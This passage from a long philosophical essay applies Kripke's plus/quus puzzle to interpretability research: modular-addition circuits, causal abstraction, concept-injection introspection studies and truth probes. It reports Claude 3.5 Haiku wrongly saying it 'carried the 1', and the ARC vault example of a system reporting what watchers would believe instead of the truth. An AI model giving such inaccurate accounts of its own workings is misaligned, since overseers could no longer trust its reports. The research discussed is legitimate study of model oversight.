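| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | −0.97 | −0.80 | 0.18 | −0.43 |

The evidence for this account is good. A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, and when they removed all the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before.

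An engineer can also run such a network on all 12,769 pairs. If every output is right, this rules out every quus-like rival function on these inputs, because a rival would have to differ on at least one pair. This removes the finitude problem, which could never be removed this way for a person using ordinary addition, because ordinary addition covers infinitely many pairs.

Even a perfect table doesn't determine which operation it describes. Suppose that each symbol n stands for the remainder when 4ⁿ is divided by 227. The symbols 1, 2 and 3 then stand for 4, 16 and 64. The row "1 and 2 give 3" records that 4 × 16 = 64, and the other 12,768 rows are also true as multiplications if we again take remainders. So the same table describes an adder or a multiplier, depending on what the symbols stand for, and the engineer's labels determine that.

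Trained networks use this correspondence. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a network for modular multiplication that in effect converts numbers to exponents and adds them. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks using the waves that suit addition. They found every frequency mixed together and concluded that the method was fundamentally different from the one used for addition and harder to interpret. A simple pattern appeared when the analysis used waves that suit multiplication.

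### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always learn to add in the same way. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention, which lets a transformer weigh parts of its input differently from case to case, and one with fixed attention. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles. According to Zhong and colleagues, the first kind used the procedure just described, which they call the clock, and the second used a different one, which they call the pizza.

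The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add to one o'clock, and their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The difference between the algorithms shows in the scores they give to a candidate c, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers in the simplest case:

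clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in scores from each main circle, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. When the researchers removed all but one circle from this network, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right and failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

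Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the networks had learned two different algorithms. They examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found nearly the same flat disc of activations in the supposed clock as in the pizza. The supposed clock also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a pattern that was meant to identify a pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single method, at a more abstract level. On its account, networks of both kinds approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions.

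The shared disc is a serious problem for the claim that the first network was a clock. Even so, the clock and the pizza are different procedures for the same function, so an observer can't tell which one a network uses from a complete table of its answers. This doesn't help Kripke's sceptic, because the clock and the pizza have the same extension, while plus and quus do not. Whether a network uses the clock or the pizza does matter for what would happen if part of it were damaged or changed.

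### Swapping internal states

To find out which procedure a network uses, researchers intervene by changing an internal state and seeing how the output changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the two pairs have the same relation between their pictures. If one pair is two stars and the other is two moons, the answer is yes, because the pictures in each pair match. If the second pair is a sun and a cloud, the answer is no, because only the stars match.

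One algorithm for this task has three steps:

1. Check whether the first pair matches.
2. Check whether the second pair matches.
3. Answer yes if the two checks gave the same result.

Suppose an observer thinks a network runs this algorithm and a certain group of activations holds the result of step 2. She runs the network on two stars and two moons, and it outputs "yes". She then runs it on two stars, and a sun with a cloud, and saves that group of activations. Finally, she runs the first example again with the saved activations in place of the originals. This is called an interchange intervention. If she is right, the output will change to "no", because the first pair still matches but the saved activations came from a second pair that doesn't. If the output is still "yes", she was wrong about the algorithm or about which activations hold the result of step 2.

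If every prediction of this kind comes true, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols, the condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The mapping τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm. The equation requires that applying i to the network and then translating the resulting state with τ gives the same result as applying ω(i) to the algorithm.

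An interchange intervention can only use states that some input produces, which limits what it can show about quus. Suppose the observer suspects that the network trained on sums below 57 runs an algorithm for quus, whose first step checks whether both numbers are below 57. Every training sum passes this check, so swapping states between training sums can't test this step. To test it, she has to give the network larger numbers.

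### Heuristics and sums in Llama

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, so it may not have learned anything as neat as a circle. In "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that several language models rely on a "bag of heuristics". Different neurons respond to different simple patterns, and each makes the answers that fit its pattern more likely. For 68 + 57, one might favour answers between 120 and 130 while another favours answers ending in 5, and together they favour 125. Researchers at Anthropic described a similar combination of a rough estimate and an exact last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such a model might have no usable pattern for some range of numbers, and its answers would go wrong there.

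In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to add 6 and 8 in ordinary base ten, get 14, and then convert 14 to February. Although it represents months in a circle, it doesn't seem to count around that circle as the small networks do.

Their main evidence comes from interchange interventions. When they took the state in which the model had combined the two numbers in "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to output "February". When they moved a state from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14 and never a month. They traced much of the computation to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching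 off all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

The 28 neurons fall into groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron, for example, responds when one number is even and the other is odd, which makes the sum odd. Taken separately, the neurons look much like heuristics, so these findings differ less from those of Nikankin and colleagues than they first seem to. The case for calling them an algorithm is that their results combine (whether a sum is odd and its remainder after division by 5 determine its last digit) and that the same neurons are used for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding such a general mechanism supports trusting the model on untested sums, as long as the model keeps using it. However, the addition problems only used numbers up to 100, so these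 results don't explain how a model adds 16-digit numbers.

The experiments also show that a single state may not determine which number it represents. When the researchers moved the state for 14 from a months question into an addition problem, the model sometimes output 114. All six cycles divide evenly into 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point in each. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds place when it deals with months.

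### Mistakes and exceptions

Internal evidence can help to show where an answer went wrong. The model often fails on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" Feucht and colleagues took its internal state from months questions it got wrong and inserted it into addition problems. The model then output the correct sum, such as 30, in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, such as 30 to June. This is a better reason to call the wrong answer a mistake than any table of answers could give.

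*The Shape of Addition* (2026) similarly distinguishes the true carry in column addition from the carry that a model represents. In 19 + 19, the true carry into the tens column is 1. If the pupil who never carries were a network, an observer might find that it represents this carry as 0.

But 0 is a mistake only if she is running the usual algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss this difficulty using the picture-matching task. Suppose that a network follows the three steps exactly, except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. A second algorithm, with this exception written into it, fits the network perfectly. Strictly speaking, the network implements this second algorithm by their definition, so its output for the pair is correct, even though it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair.

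They mention two reasons for still preferring the first, simpler algorithm. The wider system might treat the odd output as an error and tend to correct it, as the pupil did when she crossed out 28. Or the simpler algorithm might better predict what the network will do elsewhere. Either reason may be good enough in practice. But this raises Kripke's question about breakdowns again, and here we can't answer it by appealing to an intended program, because nobody intended one.

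### Thousands of explanations for one small network

So far the rival algorithms have differed on at least one pair of pictures. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked about identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence singles out one explanation of a network's computation. Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. It computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

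They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still do the whole job when everything else is cut away. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. This often allows more than one answer. Suppose that a neuron simply adds its two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | Read with threshold 0.5 | Read with threshold 1.5 |
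|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. Some interpretations fail because they don't fit the neurons that come next, but many remain. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for where the network might run them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly when tested with interchange interventions, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's activations.

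Some of these explanations can be compatible, since a network can contain two circuits that would each be enough to produce its behavior. But a claim that a neuron computes AND does seem to conflict with a claim that it computes OR. Méloux and colleagues found that looking for the simplest explanation didn't single one out, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an otherwise different account.

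XOR on two inputs is an extreme case because it has only four possible input combinations (apart from a little noise), so an explanation has few cases to get right. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, which suggests that more demanding training rules some out. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so it is unclear whether task demands or size has the stronger effect there.

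This result is less alarming for the plus and quus question than it looks. The explanations all imply that the network computes XOR, and anyone can confirm this by running it. They differ on how it does so, which means that people using different explanations may predict different outputs for an unfamiliar input, such as 0.5.

### Which mappings to allow

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proving that under fairly mild assumptions any network can count as running any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Geiger and colleagues summarize these assumptions as requiring that the network gives the right answers, that it is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and that its layers lose roughly no information. A network that adds using the clock algorithm could therefore also count as using the pizza algorithm,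 or column addition with carries. The theorem doesn't let it count as computing quus on sums where plus and quus differ, because its answers there would be wrong for quus.

If a layer preserves all the information about the two numbers being added, a complicated enough mapping can recover the numbers from the activations and compute the carry. The mapping will then appear to show a carry in a network that has never used one. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar argument much earlier, that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object runs almost any program.

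The usual reply is to restrict the mappings, most often to linear ones, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but can't bend it. There is evidence that looking for linear mappings is useful. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, supposed that a network represents 4 − 7 by combining a code for "4 in first position" with a code for "7 in second position", then applying a linear transformation. They replaced networks' own representations with ones built from this formula, and the outputs changed little. They report such structure in seven language models. They could also edit a representation so that a network treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

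Linear mappings often work, but that doesn't explain why non-linear ones shouldn't count. One justification for excluding them is that each layer begins with weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can use linearly encoded information directly. This seems a good reason to look for linear codes first, but it isn't a reason to rule out other codes, because networks also apply non-linear functions, and researchers have found small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Requiring linearity also wouldn't remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, since their interpretations of single neurons needed only a threshold.

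Someone could instead favor more natural mappings, as Lewis favored more natural properties, but they would face the same problems. Or we could first decide what the network's states represent, perhaps from its training history, and then allow only mappings that respect this. But that would be circular for anyone who hoped to learn what the states represent by finding the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave the definition unrestricted. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, because each such mapping would, at least in principle, let someone control the network through the algorithm. But they argue that most of these algorithms lack explanatory value. Researchers nearly always want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried. If a child solves the picture-matching task by the three steps, she should also be able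 to solve it with arrows that point up or down. An algorithm supports predictions like this only if the mapping picks out states that the network relies on when it processes new inputs.

On this view, the right restriction is an empirical matter and may differ between networks and tasks. That is sensible for an engineer, but it can't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, because it selects mappings by how well they predict outputs. If a network trained on small sums outputs 5 for 68 + 57, a mapping that predicted 5 passes the test.

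## What language models can report about their own states

If an engineer can't tell from a language model's activations which rule it uses, she could ask it. People often ask one another how they did a sum, and usually believe the answer. With a model, the engineer can also compare the answer with a record of its activations.

A model's internal state could resemble a felt signal in three ways. It could affect what the model does, just as finding a name familiar affects whether someone tries to answer a question about it. The model might be able to report it. Or it could feel like something to be in that state. Even in people, a state can have some of these features without the others. For example, people keep their balance using signals they couldn't describe. Researchers have tested how a model's states affect its behaviour and its reports, but no experiment of this kind shows that a model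 feels anything.

### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

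They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They scored each pattern by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. One pattern was activated almost only by known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was activated almost only by unknown ones, including the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

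Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the models used these patterns by steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations while the model runs. They asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name pattern made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing the pattern from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name pattern led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

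These patterns affect behaviour much as a feeling of familiarity does, but the experiment doesn't show that a model can report them. They are also an imperfect guide to what the model knows. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports signs that recognising a name and retrieving facts about it involve separate mechanisms, so a model could recognise a name without having the facts. If a model gets exactly one fact about a player right, we can't determine from the pattern whether that is enough to count as knowing him.

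### Injecting a concept

A model's reports about its internal states are harder to test than the effects of those states on behaviour, because a model can produce a convincing description by imitating descriptions in its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first published 2025) addressed this by putting a known state into a model and then asking the model about it, a method he called concept injection.

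To get a state for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, v. He then added v to the model's activations h at one layer while it answered a different question:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into the model's network on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.

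A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last requirement, a model could have succeeded by inferring the injection from its own words, such as repeated mentions of bread.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. So a "yes" from this model was good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was poor evidence against one. For example, if 50 out of 100 trials included an injection, and the model said yes on ten of those and no on all the others, 40 of its 90 denials would be wrong.

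Sometimes a state affects a model's output, but the model doesn't report the state correctly. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model said in one response that there was no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey sets four criteria for calling a model's description of its own state introspective:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: it depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
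- Internality: this influence doesn't pass through the model's own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as a state of its own, such as "a thought about bread", and doesn't simply turn an impulse to say "bread" into words.

He says his experiments don't directly demonstrate the fourth. They do offer some indirect evidence for it, since an impulse to say "bread" wouldn't by itself explain why the model answers "yes" to a question about injections. The injections also didn't give Opus 4.1 a general tendency to say yes, because it did not say yes more often when he injected the same concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was no.

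Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the sceptic's question about what the woman meant in the past. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the answer himself, for example with "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the answer an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its activations while it processed the sentence, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting "bread" after the filled-in answer did not have this effect.

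The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text in its context. That state was misleading here, because the model had never chosen the word. But even a reliable record of this kind would show only which word the model had been about to output, not what determines how that word is used in new cases.

### Something unusual, or an injection?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its usable responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest figures were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

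The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. "Apple" made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On their account, a model often gets the concept right because the injection also makes it more likely to talk about that concept. To test this, they placed the injected word in the model's earlier reply, which improved naming more than detection.

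If the alarm signal is much the same for bread, constellations and justice, the model can't use it to identify which concept it is using, let alone to work out how to extend that concept. The signal is then rather like the headache in Kripke's example, which comes whenever someone thinks of the plus sign but doesn't help them work out the answer to a new sum.

Their controls also give some reason for caution. In 29 per cent of trials at one layer and strength, injections led Qwen to report that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. The main effect remained at the layers where these answers were less common. The test is even less reliable in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the injection question with questions such as whether humans can breathe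 underwater without equipment, and finds that a general shift towards answering "yes" confounds the results.

Models can also fail to report a signal that is present in their internal states. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which the models denied any injection, and estimated from the middle layers how strongly the models favoured "yes" over "no", as a ratio. This ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell in the late layers, before the model answered.

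Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic objection. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. (The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.)

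This is the problem of plus and quus again, applied to a word for an internal state. The models may have wrongly reported an injection, or they may have correctly reported something unusual. Singh and colleagues count these answers as mistakes, which is reasonable because the instructions defined the two cases. But the earlier trials could not have shown whether "yes" meant an injection or something unusual.

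They also argue that even perfect performance would not establish introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passed some threshold. Such a rule might detect injections very reliably without representing them as changes to itself. To distinguish this rule from real self-monitoring, researchers would need evidence about how the model produces its reports as well as how often they are right.

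### What a model can put into words

One way to get such evidence is to find the states that reports draw on. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a method for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how small changes to the activations h affect the final layer, both at the current word and later in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

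J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a set of activations by J and converting the result into word scores, as the model's last step does, gives a list of words that the activations tend to make the model produce. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the model could produce in many situations, not only what it is about to produce in this one.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared on the list just before the model output it. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

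This is partly expected, because the method looks for states that influence words. The rest of the activations contribute surprisingly little to reports, however. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into the part their method captures and the remainder. The captured part typically made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Yet swapping that part alone put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

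Other tests show the model using information that its reports don't depend on. In one, researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the reportable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
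| Say whether the language changes partway through (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

With the same change to its activations, the model called the language French in one task but kept writing Spanish in another. Line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no number appeared among its reportable states. When it was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and it answered 46. Swapping the pattern for each number in the forties with the pattern for one in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

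Asking a model what rule it is following may not reveal that rule, because the state that produces its answer may not be the state that guides how it continues. An engineer who had only the answer "French" would wrongly predict the next sentence.

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when many processes in the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether such states in a model are felt. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. One reason they mention is that these models lack a global workspace. The findings of Gurnee and colleagues weaken that reason somewhat, but they don't weaken another reason, which is that the models lack the feedback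 loops found in brains.

### Describing a tendency and explaining a sum

The injected states are single concepts such as "bread". To help distinguish plus from quus, a model would have to report something more like a rule.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on a narrower set of examples. In one experiment, each example was a choice between options, and the target answer was always the riskier one. The examples never described this preference. When asked to describe its attitude to choosing between lotteries, the model answered "Risk-seeking".

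The answer is accurate, and the model didn't copy it from the fine-tuning examples, but it is very general. Suppose every choice in the fine-tuning involved less than $10,000. "Risk-seeking" would describe a model that always gambles, but people might also use it for one that gambles below $10,000 and plays safe above it, so we can't tell from the answer which of these rules the model follows.

Models can also give more exact reports. Lindsey describes how Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. For example, a model might learn to give a flat's size three times as much weight as its distance from a station. The models could then report their weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves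 rather than observing their states as they made a choice. Such knowledge would still be useful, just as it is useful for a person to know she is impatient even if she doesn't notice each impatient thought.

Models can also predict their own answers. Felix Binder and colleagues report in *Looking Inward* (2024) that models trained to predict properties of their own behaviour predicted them better than other models trained on the same data. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by simulating its answer, as a person might. If the woman were asked what she would say to 68 + 57, she would probably work out the sum. She would then know what she would answer, but nothing new about what made the answer correct.

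The best-known case of a wrong report concerns the sum 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the answer 95, and found that it computes a rough estimate and an exact last digit in parallel, then combines them.

When a user asked how it got the answer, the model said that it carried the 1, as in ordinary column addition. That method also gives 95, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. The model's report therefore fails Lindsey's test of accuracy.

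Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain carrying from the many human explanations in its training text, but also had to learn to get sums right without writing out any steps. Nothing required it to calculate the way people describe, so the explanation and the calculation could develop separately.

People do something similar. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give plausible explanations of their own behaviour that don't reflect its real causes. An adult who just remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 might say, when asked how she got the answer, that she counted up from 9.

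Models can describe their attitude to risk but not their own method of addition. This may be because "risk-seeking" describes a pattern in the model's choices, whereas "I carried the 1" describes the steps that led to an answer. Risk-taking also has a familiar name, while the two routes Haiku uses for addition do not. Lindsey reports that other researchers have produced both the risky choices and the accurate description of them by adding a single pattern of activations. This explanation is only a guess, since nobody has tested both kinds of report in the same model under the same conditions.

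The wrong explanation could lead someone to expect the model to add numbers of any length correctly, because carrying works for all of them, but the model's estimate may be too rough for some sums.

### If the report is accurate

Suppose that a later model describes its internal states perfectly, and an engineer confirms every detail. Asked how it answered 68 + 57, the model reports that one pattern favoured numbers around 125 and another favoured numbers ending in 5, so it output 125.

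Suppose a second model outputs 5. It reports that it checked whether both numbers were below 57, found that they were not, and so gave 5. The engineer confirms this report too. Both reports are accurate, so their accuracy can't be what makes 125 right and 5 wrong. To call the second model mistaken, we need to know that it was supposed to add, and we can't learn that from its report. This is why Kripke could allow the woman full access to her own mind and still ask what made 125 correct.

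Someone could reply, along the lines of Wright's account of first-person authority, that a model's sincere statement "I mean addition" helps determine what the model means, rather than only describing an existing state. The experiments on introspection can't support this reply, because they test reports against states that researchers identified independently, and so treat the reports as descriptions that may be false.

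The model that made up facts about Wilson Brown shows the same gap in a more ordinary case. If it could report its known-name pattern, it might correctly report that the pattern was active. It would still be wrong to give Brown a date of birth, because no such player exists. People can check the pattern by finding out whether the named person exists, but checking the sum wouldn't answer the sceptic about "+", who already accepts that it is 125.

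## Whether internal states predict how a network treats new cases

An engineer can train a probe on a model's activations and use it to predict how the model will treat an unfamiliar input, without relying on the model's self-reports. But she can use only finitely many examples to work out what an activation stands for. As with plus and quus, other labels fit those examples equally well but differ on new cases.

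### Two probes that agree so far

Suppose a network computes two numbers for each input sentence. In the engineer's sample, the numbers are (1, 1) for every true sentence and (−1, −1) for every false one. One probe reads only the first number, and another only the second.

| Activations | Probe reading the first number | Probe reading the second number |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | true | true |
| (−1, −1) | false | false |
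| (1, −1) (new) | true | false |

Both probes are perfect on the sample. So is any probe that calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

and answers "true" when the score is above zero, as long as w₁ + w₂ is positive. (Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations, and w₁ and w₂ are the probe's own weights.) For a new sentence with activations (1, −1), the score is w₁ − w₂, and nothing in the sample determines whether that should be positive or negative.

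In 2023, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had designed to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The probes did well on plain statements such as "Paris is in France" but often failed on negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". They may have learned to detect whether the words in a sentence belong together, which is a sign of truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

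Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries it, from its content, what it represents. An engineer can identify the vehicle correctly and still be wrong about the content. For example, she may have found the state that a network uses whenever it processes a picture of a cat without knowing whether that state represents cats or cat-shaped things.

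*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in machine translation. A mechanism that seems to track a person's gender might instead track profession, which often correlates with gender. Both readings are reproducible, so repeating the analysis doesn't distinguish them. Researchers need cases where the two readings lead to different predictions, perhaps sentences about male midwives.

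### What is true and what people would believe

The best-known version of this problem comes from a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. They train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" and mark its answers by what they can see.

The system might learn to report whether the diamond is there or to predict what the people watching would say. The two rules give the same answers unless the people are fooled, for example by a thief who takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the first number in our example tracks the diamond and the second tracks what people would believe, the activations after the theft are (−1, 1). A probe that reads the second number will wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

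In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used real models to study probes meant to find what a model knows without being told which answers are true. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the probes often picked out her opinion instead.

The engineer can learn more from an intervention than from a probe. She can change the first number from 1 to −1, leave the second alone, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the network uses the first number. If changing the second number never changes the output, the network ignores that number, at least for these inputs, even if a probe can read it.

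But she still doesn't know what the first number represents. It might track the diamond itself, or any object of the right weight on the pedestal, and her intervention would have the same effect in both cases. To find out which, she has to check what happens to the number when a thief leaves a glass copy of the same weight. Interventions can also create combinations of activations that no real input produces, and the network's response to these may predict little about its other behavior.

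### Predicting errors from a mechanism

Since any label has alternatives, it helps to test whether it still predicts well on inputs that differ from those used to find it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict whether the model's answers were correct in five tasks, first on ordinary prompts and then on altered ones.

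In one task, the model had to say whether the price of an item lay between two limits. Earlier research had found that models solve it by checking the price against each limit and then combining the results. Huang and colleagues used this in a method they call counterfactual simulation:

1. Use interchange interventions on ordinary prompts to find the activations that hold the result of a check.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, for example one with prices in lira instead of dollars, and save those activations.
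3. Put them into several ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm implies.

A high count suggests that the model has processed the new prompt in its usual way, so its answer is probably correct. Huang and colleagues compared the count with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer) and with a probe they trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

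| Task and change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing a name, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
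| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings. The price task shows that ordinary prompts are not enough to choose a method. The probe scored higher on those prompts, at 0.96 against 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. With the new currency format, the probe fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86.

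This is good evidence that the states a model uses to produce its answers predict how it treats new cases better than states that only correlate with correct answers in a sample. But some activations in early layers strongly affected the output and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

The method also requires someone to propose the algorithm first, although partial knowledge can be enough. Huang and colleagues relied only on the shared format of the multiple-choice questions, which covered subjects from algebra to law. The engineer also has to run the model on the new prompt before she can make the prediction, so she can use the method to flag a doubtful answer but not to identify in advance which prompts will cause trouble.

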